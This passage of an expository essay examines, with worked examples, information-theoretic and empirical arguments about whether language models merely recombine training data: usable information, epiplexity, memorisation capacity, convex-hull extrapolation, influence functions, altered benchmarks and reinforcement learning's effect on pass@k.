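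A small example shows how computation can raise V-information. Let X be two fair coin tosses, each written as 0 or 1, and let Y be 1 if the tosses differ and 0 if they match. Shannon's mutual information between X and Y is 1 bit, because the tosses determine Y. Suppose V contains only predictors that take a weighted sum of the two numbers and convert it to a probability with the logistic function, a standard S-shaped curve. The best of these assigns probability one half to each value of Y, whatever the tosses, so the V-information is zero. If a helper that sees only the tosses first works out whether they differ and passes on a single 1 or 0, the same kind of predictor can predict Y perfectly, and the V-information rises to 1 bit.

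Xu and colleagues' main example is encryption. An RSA message and its decrypted text carry the same Shannon information about the sender's plans, because each determines the other, but a reader who can't decrypt the message can use only the decrypted text. The same reasoning applies to image recognition, where each layer of a network may turn pixels into features that make the label easier to predict. It also explains the results with linear probes on Othello-GPT, since a probe measures what a very limited observer can read from the activations.

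This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which still holds for Shannon information. If the observer already knows how common each answer is, usable information cannot exceed Shannon information, because a restricted observer never predicts better than an unrestricted one. Computation can therefore raise usable information only up to that limit.

Judea Pearl, whose remark about curve fitting opened the case for the reorganisation view, accepts this point. In *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research* (2021), he distinguishes summarising, which loses information, from re-formatting, which keeps all the information and makes some of it explicit. For example, a sound wave and the list of its frequencies are equivalent, but some features that are hard to see in the wave are easy to see in the list. He adds that it is a mistake to equate human knowledge with the sense data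 it came from, because how a mind stores knowledge matters as much as the data. His objection to deep learning therefore does not rest on premise 2.

### How much structure there is to learn

V-information measures how well a limited observer can predict something, but not how much the observer has to learn to do so. Finzi and colleagues also object that it limits the time needed to use a predictor but not the time needed to find it. In January 2026 they proposed a measure called epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity".

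Their definition considers every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T. It selects the program P* with the smallest value of

|P| + the average of log₂(1/P(X))

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the number of bits needed to record the data using the program's predictions, which is the kind of loss used in pretraining. The epiplexity of the data is the length of P*, and their time-bounded entropy is the second term for P*.

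Random digits have high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the short program "every digit is equally likely" predicts them as well as any other. A sequence that endlessly alternates 0 and 1 is low in both, while text is high in both because it is partly unpredictable but also full of regularities that a program has to describe.

Nobody can search through all programs, so the researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method adds up how far the loss is above its final value at each training step. If the data are random, the loss never falls and the sum is close to zero, while a long, slow fall suggests that the network is learning a lot of structure. This method is not rigorous, and a stricter one, in which one network learns from samples that another produces, usually gave estimates several times smaller. The two methods broadly agreed on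 which datasets had more epiplexity.

Finzi and colleagues use the measure to examine three beliefs that information theory seems to support: computation cannot create information, the order of data makes no difference, and a model trained to predict data can at best match the process that generated it.

An experiment with cellular automata gives evidence against the belief that computation on existing data cannot yield new information. Each automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and at every step a fixed rule gives each cell a new value based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Researchers trained language-model-style networks to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. Under rule 15 the networks learned the task almost at once, so there was little structure to find. Under rule 30 they made no progress, as if the outcome were random. Under rule 54 the loss kept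 falling slowly as the researchers used more computation, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The three rules are equally short and the starting rows were random in each case, so the extra structure came from running rule 54.

The belief that order doesn't matter follows from an identity in Shannon's theory, H(X) + H(Y|X) = H(Y) + H(X|Y). But order can matter a lot for a learner with limited computation. After reading 83 and 97, predicting 8051 takes one multiplication, whereas going from 8051 to 83 takes a search. Finzi and colleagues tested this with a large collection of chess games. Some networks read the moves and then the final position, while others read the final position first. The second order was harder to predict and had a higher estimated epiplexity, presumably because the network had to work out how the position could have arisen. After fine-tuning on new tasks, both kinds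 of network did equally well at choosing the best move in chess puzzles, but those trained on the harder order were clearly better at judging which side had the better position. The difference in epiplexity disappeared with small computing budgets.

The belief about matching the source is closest to the reorganisation view, since it suggests that a model of human text cannot go beyond the humans who wrote it. Finzi and colleagues quote Ilya Sutskever's argument about a murder mystery. The author chose the murderer in advance, but a model that predicts the name just before the detective reveals it has to infer it from the clues. Predicting a text can therefore require abilities that its author did not need to write it.

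They built a small version of this. A program made a random table of the probabilities with which each of eight symbols follows another, and used it to generate a sequence of 512 symbols. The network received the sequence and a copy of the table with some parts missing. Generating the sequence required only looking up probabilities in the table, but predicting it well also required estimating the missing entries from the symbols already seen. The network's final loss matched the theoretical minimum for a predictor that did both. The estimated epiplexity was higher when part of the table was missing than when all or none of it was.

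These are small, artificial tasks, and Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, regardless of whether that structure is useful elsewhere. They think the size of the program that generated the data probably sets no fixed limit on the size of the program a learner needs, but they have not proved this. More computation also does not always increase the amount of structure learned. In another test with rule 54, epiplexity dropped abruptly above a certain compute budget, when a network that worked through the steps one at a time overtook the others, probably because it had found the short rule itself.

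Their comparison of ordinary datasets is more relevant to language models. Text had the highest epiplexity, ahead of chess games and small images, and more than 99% of the information in the images was random detail. The high epiplexity of text may help explain why pretraining on it has transferred to so many other tasks.

Premise 2 is therefore true of Shannon information but false of usable information. The data processing inequality, I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W), supports the argument for the reorganisation view only if premise 2 refers to Shannon information. Premise 3 then follows only if "rearrangement" covers everything computed from the records. The inequality does not require a model's output to stay close to recorded passages.

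### Language models as lossy compressors

The most developed recent use of information theory against the scaling view comes from the complexity researcher Hector Zenil. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) reject the suggestion that language models approximate an ideal method of prediction. Ray Solomonoff devised this method in the 1960s. It gives each program that could have produced the data so far a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the program's length in bits, and combines the programs' weighted predictions of what comes next. After 2, 4, 6, 8, the short program "list the even numbers" has a lot of weight and predicts 10. No computer can carry out the method exactly.

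Zenil and colleagues argue that pretraining pushes a model to match the probabilities in its training data, and that nothing in the loss favours short explanations over long ones. More computation on the same objective brings the model nearer to the same optimum. In their account, a language model is a lossy compressor, which discards part of the original, and it is tuned to statistical regularities in its text rather than to whatever produced them.

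They then turn to self-improvement. Suppose a model with output distribution Q generates the training data for its successor R. The successor's average loss is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

where D measures the mismatch between the two and is zero only if they are identical. The best possible successor is thus a copy. In a simplified model where each generation replaces its data with N samples from the last, the outputs also lose on average a fraction 1/N of their diversity at every step. A loop of this kind may change the model but gives it no direction in which to improve. For that, Zenil and colleagues say, a system needs a criterion it does not itself supply, such as a measurement or a proof checker. It also needs "symbolic model synthesis", by which they mean building explicit structures such as programs, equations or causal models and testing what follows from them.

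One test of self-training used 48 hidden rules that generate strings of 0s and 1s. A system that kept adding its own predictions to its evidence remained perfectly consistent with that evidence, but after 14 rounds it predicted the true continuation with only 53.8% accuracy, close to chance. When an outside source instead supplied one true digit per round, at random positions, accuracy reached 99%.

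Their comparison of learning methods is weaker evidence. After seeing 16 digits from each hidden rule, a small transformer predicted the next 64 with 54.4% accuracy. A second method took a prepared list of 11,250 rules and averaged the predictions of those that fitted the 16 digits, weighting them equally. It reached 74.8%, but its list included the right rule, whereas the transformer had trained on the 16 digits alone. Giving more weight to rules with shorter programs, as Solomonoff's method would, lowered the second method's accuracy to 65.4%.

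Zenil and colleagues also tested 26 existing language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, comparing their predictions of digit sequences with those of a simple code that estimates each digit's probability from how often it has appeared. Any predictor that gives this code a weight of one tenth in its mixture can fall behind it by at most log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, on any sequence. After 24 digits, on their worst sequences, the best model was 4.5 bits behind and the median model 36.5. On longer sequences, the gap for the three closest models settled at about 7 to 13 bits, as it would if they gave the code a lower weight, while three others kept falling further behind. So these models do not behave like the researchers' reference mixture. The models are small by current standards, and Zenil and colleagues note that the test does not rule out Solomonoff-like reasoning in neural systems.

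The current version of the paper avoids resting its case on the data processing inequality. It states that the theorem sets a ceiling but cannot distinguish between a statistical predictor, a theorem prover and a program-search system that all work from the same evidence. It gives factoring as one example of a computation that reveals what the input already implied.

They also give a simple formula for a search with a limited budget. If a ball is in one of n boxes and the searcher may open b of them, the information gained about its position is on average

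log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) × log₂(n − b)

With eight boxes, this is 0.54 bits after opening one box, 2 bits after four and the full 3 bits after seven. The boxes hold the same information throughout, and the bound does not show which searcher will find the ball first.

The rest of their argument applies to a model that learns only by imitating its own output, not to a system that can check its work. A model could factor many numbers slowly, confirm each answer by multiplying, discard the wrong ones and train its successor to give the factors directly. The checked answers contain no new Shannon information, but the successor would not be a copy of the original, because its training data would leave out the wrong answers. Zenil and colleagues accept this kind of check as an outside criterion, and their conclusion is less harsh on deep learning than their title. They say that a neural network able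 to build and test explicit models would meet their requirement, and that recent systems from leading AI developers, including Fable and Astra, are no longer purely statistical models.

### What observation leaves open

In the factoring example, the data determined the answer and only the computation remained to be done. The limit does apply to questions that the data do not settle, such as those that Pearl's ladder of causation concerns. Suppose a survey of 1,000 people finds the following.

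| | Sleeps badly | Sleeps well |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks coffee in the evening | 400 | 100 |
| Drinks no coffee in the evening | 100 | 400 |

One explanation is that evening coffee spoils sleep. Half the people drink it for unrelated reasons, and it raises the share who sleep badly from 20% to 80%. Another is that bad sleep leads people to drink evening coffee. Half the people sleep badly for unrelated reasons, and 80% of them drink it, compared with 20% of good sleepers. Both explanations produce exactly this table. But if everyone gave up evening coffee, 200 people would sleep badly under the first explanation and 500 under the second.

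Surveying more people would not help, since both explanations imply the same distribution of results for every survey of this type. If W is which explanation is true and X is the survey data, then I(X;W) is zero, and by the data processing inequality nothing computed from X can provide information about W, however large the network. A network could predict sleep from coffee as accurately as the data allow and still provide no basis for advising anyone to give up coffee.

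Pearl concludes that learning needs both data and a model of how the data came about. With further assumptions or measurements, observation can sometimes be enough. For instance, if the survey also recorded when each person's bad sleep and coffee drinking began, the dates might count against one of the explanations. The assumptions still have to come from outside the table.

Defenders of language models can reply that the training data include reports of experiments as well as surveys. A report of a trial that randomly assigned volunteers to coffee or a decaffeinated drink would distinguish the two explanations, and a model trained on that report could contain the answer. Pearl acknowledged this gap in his own proof after trying ChatGPT. The reply works for questions that someone has already tested and written about. On an untested question, a model limited to existing text may still be able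 to reason from related experiments, but it could be in the same position as the reader of the survey.

A system that can act is not limited in this way. The data processing inequality assumes that nobody goes back to W after collecting X, but an agent that runs the coffee trial does. Reinforcement learning also gives a model new data by scoring what it tries. Computation can then help choose what to measure. In the experiment with hidden rules, Zenil and colleagues had one system request the digit on which its leading candidate rules differed most. It identified the rules after 5.04 rounds on average, compared with 7.25 when the digits came at random.

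Even then, a system learns only what its instruments record. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026), in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, describe this limit in fundamental physics. The Large Hadron Collider produces 40 million proton collisions a second, and its detectors must select which to keep within microseconds. No later analysis can recover information that the detectors failed to capture. Cosmologists have only one universe to observe and cannot rerun it under other conditions. According to Grosso and colleagues, neither scale nor better optimisation can remove experimental constraints like these.

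## Recall, recombination and extrapolation

In its narrow sense, premise 3 means that trained models only stitch recorded passages together or stay close to them. Researchers have tested this in several ways, and their results are easier to interpret after separating four things a model might be doing when it answers a question.

| Term | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Reproduces an answer that it stored in training | The training text contains 23 + 45 = 68, and the model repeats it |
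| Interpolation | Estimates an answer from known cases on either side | The text contains 23 + 45 = 68 and 25 + 45 = 70, and the model answers 69 for 24 + 45 |
| Recombination | Joins pieces that the text contains only separately | One document contains 7 − 4 = 3 and another 3 × 7 = 21, and the model joins them to answer (7 − 4) × 7 |
| Extrapolation | Answers correctly outside the range or kind of case that the text covers | The text contains only sums of numbers with up to three digits, and the model adds six-digit numbers correctly |

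A correct answer does not show which of these happened, since a model that had learned to add would also answer 69. To tell them apart, researchers have to know what the training data contained, change the question so one explanation no longer works, or examine the network's internal calculation, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition.

Recombination is the least precise of the four terms. It can mean joining stored results, as in the table, or applying a method from one document to numbers the user has just typed in. Only the first fits the narrow sense of premise 3.

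### How much a model can store

A model that worked mainly by recall would need room to store everything it recalls. Researchers can measure that room because any program that predicts text can also compress it. Arithmetic coding gives short codes to likely continuations and long codes to unlikely ones. If a model gives the next piece of text a probability of p, its code takes about log₂(1/p) bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and about 10 bits for one in a thousand. A receiver with the same model can recover the text from the code. The length of the code is the pretraining loss in different units, so a network that predicts text better also compresses it better.

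*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses this link to define storage. A model has stored something about a string if the string takes fewer bits to encode with the model than without it.

They began with random strings, where a network has nothing to learn except the strings. They picked each of a string's 64 symbols at random from 2,048 possibilities. Since 2¹¹ is 2,048, a symbol takes 11 bits and a string takes 704 bits. If a trained network can encode a string in 500 bits, it must hold 204 bits of information about that string. The sum of these differences over all the strings is the total that the network has stored.

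Morris and colleagues repeated this with increasingly large collections. The networks stored small collections completely, but with larger ones the total stored levelled off at about 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. Each parameter took up 16 bits of computer memory. Doubling this to 32 bits raised the average stored only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra memory wasn't used to store the strings. The true capacity may be higher, because gradient descent can miss more efficient ways to store them.

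Memorisation is harder to measure in ordinary text, because a network can encode a sentence in few bits without ever having seen it. Morris and colleagues give the example of a question that asks for 2¹⁰⁰, followed by the 31-digit answer, which a network that can do the arithmetic need not have stored. They therefore compare each network with a reference model that they trained on much more text, which stands in for general knowledge of the language. They count a sentence as memorised only to the extent that the network needs fewer bits for it than the reference model does. If the reference model needs 90 bits and the network needs 60, the network has memorised 30 bits. If the network needs 100 bits, it has memorised nothing, even if it predicts the sentence quite well. The reference model had seen the same sentences among many others, so the method may understate memorisation somewhat.

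As Morris and colleagues increased the amount of training text, the networks at first memorised more of it. Once the data exceeded the networks' capacity, memorisation fell and predictions on new text improved. According to the paper, one theory is that a network that cannot store every example has to share information between examples, which leads to general patterns.

Morris and colleagues also gave the networks the first half of a 64-token passage (a token is a word or part of a word) and checked whether they completed it exactly. Networks trained on very small datasets completed every passage. Those trained on large datasets completed some, but they did nearly as well on passages they had never seen, so those successes came from good prediction rather than storage. However, the researchers had removed duplicates from their data, whereas the web contains some famous passages thousands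 of times, and models can often recite them.

Current models learn from far more text than they could store. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold 28.8 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens. This assumes the rate holds for a network 400 times larger than the largest in the random-string experiment.

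The rate also varies between studies. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for another family of transformers trained on the same kind of random data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits, based on artificial facts, and gives a range of 2 to 4. It also cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database.

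Even at the highest of these rates, a model has too little capacity to work by looking up its training text. The networks did compress their data, as the reorganisation view claims. But a network that can't store its examples can keep only regularities that hold across many of them, and those may also apply to cases nobody has recorded. Capacity figures can't show how a model reached a particular answer, though, because 28.8 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes) is enough to store many facts.

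### Interpolation and the convex hull

Even a network that has not memorised its answers might only interpolate between its training examples. François Chollet argues this in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, which describes a trained model as a curve fitted to data and a kind of "interpolative database".

Chollet's argument relies on manifolds, which are curved surfaces inside a larger space. Photographs of a chair may have a million pixels each, but if only the camera angle changes, all the possible photographs lie along a single curve in the space of images. Training finds such surfaces, and the network handles a new case according to its position among the known cases. Chollet calls this local generalisation. It copes with whatever varied a lot in the training data, such as lighting or camera angle, but breaks down elsewhere. An image classifier that has seen no sofas will label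 a leopard-print sofa as a leopard. He argues that people can also cope with situations for which they have little or no data. Engineers used physics to work out how to land a rocket on the moon, whereas a network would need thousands or millions of trial launches.

In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argue against the belief that networks work well because they interpolate. They count a new example as interpolation only if it lies in the convex hull of the training set, the smallest shape without dents that contains every training example. If the examples were pins in a board, the hull would be the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

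In high dimensions, almost no new example falls inside the hull of the training data. Suppose that each image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours) and that the training set has 1,000 images. If the numbers were independent, a new image would have a 999/1,001, or 99.8%, chance of falling within the training images' range on any one number, but only about a 0.2% chance of doing so on all 3,072. Falling inside the hull is even less likely, because the image must also be within the training images' range on every weighted sum of the numbers. According to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), the reason is geometrical, as most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, the outermost 1% of the radius contains 63% of the volume.

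Real pixels are not independent, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images. They ran photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, through a trained network and kept a random selection of its 512 internal numbers for each photograph. With 10 numbers, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of the million training images. With 20 numbers the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. By this definition, nearly all successful image recognition is extrapolation. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being inside the hull is a poor guide to whether a network will do well, and that the field needs better definitions.

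Both views can be right, because they measure position differently. Suppose the training examples are 360 points on a circle, one for each degree. Their convex hull is a polygon with 360 sides, and each side runs slightly inside the circle. A new point at 40.5° lies halfway between two examples along the circle, so it counts as interpolation in Chollet's sense, but it lies just outside the polygon, so it counts as extrapolation in the sense of Balestriero and colleagues. They found the same effect with artificial data that followed a bent line through many dimensions.

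In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) reduced the last hidden layer's activations in trained networks to the few dimensions along which they mainly vary. Most test examples then fell inside the convex hull of the training examples, and networks that performed better had fewer such dimensions. Even so, the paper concludes that being inside the hull does not seem to be the criterion that matters.

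The convex hull result therefore doesn't refute Chollet's claim, but the claim is hard to test. If a network succeeds on a surprising input, a critic can always say afterwards that the input lay on a surface the network had learned. The claim is testable only if the critic states in advance which kinds of variation the training data cover, as Marcus did with his even and odd numbers.

Chollet does make one such prediction, that transformers can't learn the exact method for adding numbers digit by digit. His reason is that they consist of smooth transformations, which suit perception better than step-by-step logic. He writes that language models get only about 70% of such sums right, but that figure describes older models. The network that learned modular addition is evidence against his explanation, since it found an exact method that uses smooth circles, although a finite table of sums is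 an easier problem than adding numbers of any length.

### Images assembled from patches

Diffusion models are one type of network whose new outputs are almost literally rearrangements. A diffusion model generates an image by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. Developers train it by adding noise to real pictures and adjusting the network until it can estimate what to remove.

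In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) start from the observation that a network that met its training objective perfectly could never produce a new picture. At each step, it would calculate how likely the noisy image is to have come from each training picture, then move the image towards an average of the training pictures, weighted by these probabilities. Moving closer to one picture raises that picture's probability, which pulls the image closer still, until the two match exactly. Any originality must therefore come from the network's failure to meet its training objective.

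They trace the failure to the design of convolutional networks, a common type of image network. These networks update each pixel using only its surroundings, and they apply the same rule at every position. So the calculation compares each small region with small training patches from any picture and any position, rather than comparing the whole image with whole training pictures. Different regions match patches from different pictures, which produces a mosaic in which each pixel has the colour at the centre of the training patch that best matches its surroundings.

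In their simplest example, the training set contains only an all-black and an all-white picture, so a perfect learner could produce only those two. A network that works with 3 × 3 patches can produce any picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of the 3 × 3 block around it. Stripes two pixels wide can be produced, because each block contains six pixels of the central colour and three of the other, but a single black pixel on a white background cannot.

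To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures. The formula needs no training, but they adjusted its patch size at each step to match the networks. On four collections of small pictures, including handwritten digits and faces, the median r² between the formula's pictures and those of the best-matched network was 0.94 to 0.96. The formula also reproduced typical mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so distant parts of the picture develop into legs independently.

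For these networks, premise 3 is true in its narrow sense. Novelty also shouldn't be treated as evidence for the scaling view, because an enormous number of mosaics are possible and many of them look nothing like any training picture.

The theory fits less well when a network also has attention, the mechanism language models rely on to connect distant parts of an input. For a publicly available image model with attention layers, the theory's median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a formula that only memorises. Kamb and Ganguli observed that the model often seemed to form a coherent object from the mosaic, but they don't yet have a theory of how this happens. They studied only small networks and tiny pictures, so their result does not show that chatbots work in the same way.

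### Tracing answers to training documents

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) traced language models' answers back to the training documents that influenced them. They used influence functions, which estimate how much the probability of an answer would change if a document had counted slightly more in training. Removing each document and retraining the model to see its effect would take far too much computation for millions of documents. As a check on a smaller fine-tuning dataset, they removed the most influential documents and retrained a model, and its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random.

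The researchers examined two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million pretraining documents. For each model they used 40 factual questions, such as the year a certain library opened, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as two-step sums or the slope of a line through two points.

They then looked for the answer to each question in its 500 most influential documents, the top 0.01%. For factual questions, they found it in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For mathematical questions, they found it twice for the smaller model and never for the larger, even though they also counted cases where the steps of an answer appeared in separate documents. For 13 of the 20 two-step sums, they did find answers to steps elsewhere in the sample.

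The influential documents for mathematical questions often showed how to do the calculation. One was a JavaScript function that computes a slope as (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). Documents that gave this method in code or mathematical notation were among the 100 most influential for all 20 slope questions with the larger model and for 16 with the smaller one. The same documents also tended to influence different questions of the same type, whatever the numbers. This was rare for factual questions and for control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning.

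Ruis and colleagues point out that their results could instead mean the models rely on rare documents that the sample missed. They think this is unlikely, partly because it would be strange for a model to depend on rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers. The questions were easy, and they chose only types on which the models scored at least 80%. They do not claim that models never retrieve the answers to mathematical problems.

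This evidence fits the narrow sense of premise 3 for facts but counts against it for simple mathematics. A weaker version of the premise still holds, because people wrote the documents that contained the methods. A model that applies a recorded method to new numbers has gone beyond stored results, but it has not devised a method. School mathematics can't show whether a model could devise one.

### Altering familiar problems

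Outsiders rarely know what a commercial model's training data contained, so many researchers test for recall by altering a familiar problem. A system that has a general method should do about as well on the altered version, while one that depends on having seen the original should do worse. The best-known tests of this kind date from 2023 to 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones they examined. The scores are therefore out of date, but the arguments about how to interpret them still apply.

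Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested GPT-4 and three other models on 11 tasks whose usual rules they had changed. One task was addition in base 9, where 8 is followed by 10 because there is no digit 9. In base 9, 35 + 27 is 63, because 5 + 7 is one nine and three left over. Other tasks used a version of the programming language Python that counts from 1 instead of 0, and chess with the knights and bishops swapped. To check that the models understood the new rules, the researchers also asked simple questions, such as which number follows a given one in base 9.

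The models usually did better than chance on the altered tasks but consistently worse than on the ordinary ones. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which suggests that familiarity mattered. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap but did not close it.

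However, models that did better on the ordinary tasks mostly did better on the altered ones too, which suggests that some of the skill carried over. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. They also acknowledge that some altered tasks may be harder. For instance, sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and people with little time might also do worse on them.

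Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, applied the idea to GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was towards the high end of the range for the new versions. One explanation is that some of the test problems had ended up in the training data (contamination). But the drop was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the stronger models they tested.

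Irrelevant details had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Details like this lowered one small model's score by more than 65%, and o1-preview also did considerably worse. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem without the detail did not generally help.

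Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that language models can't reason logically and instead imitate the reasoning steps in their training data. Their results show that the models they tested were fragile, but the reason is harder to establish from scores alone. School word problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, so a model could learn from them that every number matters and still calculate correctly with the numbers it uses. Learning this mistake from the training data would partly support the critics, but it wouldn't mean that the model lacked any general method.

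In 2025 the argument moved on to reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested several of them on puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

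The reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had room for more. Shojaee and colleagues report that giving the models an explicit algorithm did not help. They conclude that the models had not developed a general ability to solve planning problems.

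*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the original test confused the length of a solution with its difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule determines every move, however many there are. In a preliminary test, the critics asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and nearly all the answers were correct. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) adds that some puzzles in the original experiments had no solution.

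The length of the answers explains only some of the failures. With 15 disks, the full list has 32,767 moves, and the models could write at most 64,000 tokens, or fewer than two per move. But *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* reports that performance deteriorated sharply beyond about eight disks, which take only 255 moves. Occasional errors could account for this. A model that makes each move correctly 99.5% of the time would complete 255 moves without a mistake in about 28% of attempts, and the 1,023 moves for ten disks in fewer than 1%. So accuracy can collapse even if the model's reliability on each move stays the same. Still, a conventional program makes no such errors, and Shojaee and colleagues are right that the models did not carry out the method exactly.

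The successful programs are not clear evidence of extrapolation either. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so the training data probably contained the solution many times. A model could recall the program and still make mistakes when working through the moves one by one.

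## What reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model

A model that has stored the Tower of Hanoi method but makes one mistake in 200 moves needs to be more reliable; it doesn't need a new method. Reinforcement learning clearly improves reliability, but researchers disagree about whether it also creates abilities that the base model lacked. The question for premise 3 is whether a model that learns from its own scored attempts can go beyond what it learned from pretraining on the human record.

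Most of the experiments use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program gives each one a 1 if its final answer is correct and a 0 if not. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one solution in a group of four is correct, its normalised score is (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and the other three get −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the correct solution's tokens and lowers the probability of the others'. If all four solutions are wrong, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

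### Counting attempts

Researchers compare models before and after this training by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each independent try, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in 64 tries (its pass@64) is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%. Someone who tested it only once would usually conclude that it could not solve the problem.

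To estimate pass@k, researchers draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate the probability that k of the n, chosen at random, include at least one correct answer. The formula is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With four answers, one of them correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in a test, and training raises this to 40% on half of the problems but cuts it to zero on the rest. Pass@1 doubles from 10% to 20%. With four tries per problem, the trained model still solves more of the test on average, 44% compared with 34%, but with eight tries it solves less, 49% compared with 57%. With 64 tries, the base model solves nearly everything and the trained model solves half. The trained model is still better for someone who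 asks only once, or who couldn't pick out the correct answer from 64.

A run of failures rules out a high chance of success but not a low one. A model with a 5% chance of success per try would fail 128 times in a row only about 0.1% of the time. With a 1% chance it would do so 28% of the time, and with a 0.1% chance 88% of the time. Zero successes in 128 tries therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance per try is below about 2.3%.

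A language model gives every possible next token some probability, however small, so the base model could in principle have written any text, and no number of failures could show that its chance of doing so is zero. The useful question is how many tries it would need. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate from one in a million to one in two, the model has gained a new ability for every practical purpose.

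### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison. It compares open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and one from Meta's Llama family, with versions that had gone through reinforcement learning. The tests covered mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. In mathematics, reinforcement learning started from base models. In the other two areas, the starting models had already had some further training, so those comparisons are weaker evidence about pretraining alone.

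The trained models were ahead at k = 1, in some cases by nearly 30% on AIME, an American competition for strong school students. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On a test called Minerva, the base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead at k = 128. A base model with 7 billion parameters solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

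Longer training widened the gap. In one run, pass@1 on new problems rose from 10.2% to 28.3% over 450 steps, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. But on MATH500, one of the easier tests, Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms and found that all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model after 256 tries (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%).

Guessing can also raise scores when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. The base model had written at least one valid solution for five of the six AIME problems they could judge, compared with four of six for the trained model. Guessing can't explain the programming results, since a program has to pass every test.

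Their claim that every line of reasoning in the trained models already existed in the base models has weaker support. They used perplexity to measure how predictable the trained model's solutions were to the base model, and found them about as predictable as the base model's own likelier solutions. But they tested only two problems, with 16 solutions per problem from each model. Perplexity is also an average over a whole solution, so a solution can score as predictable even if it contains a few choices that the base model would rarely have made.

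One comparison did show a clear gain in breadth. Yue and colleagues looked at a distilled model, which its developers had trained on solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model beat the base model at every value of k. The network could evidently learn to solve more problems by gradient descent when the examples did not come from its own attempts.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) later found the same pattern in Qwen3-14B, where reinforcement learning raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

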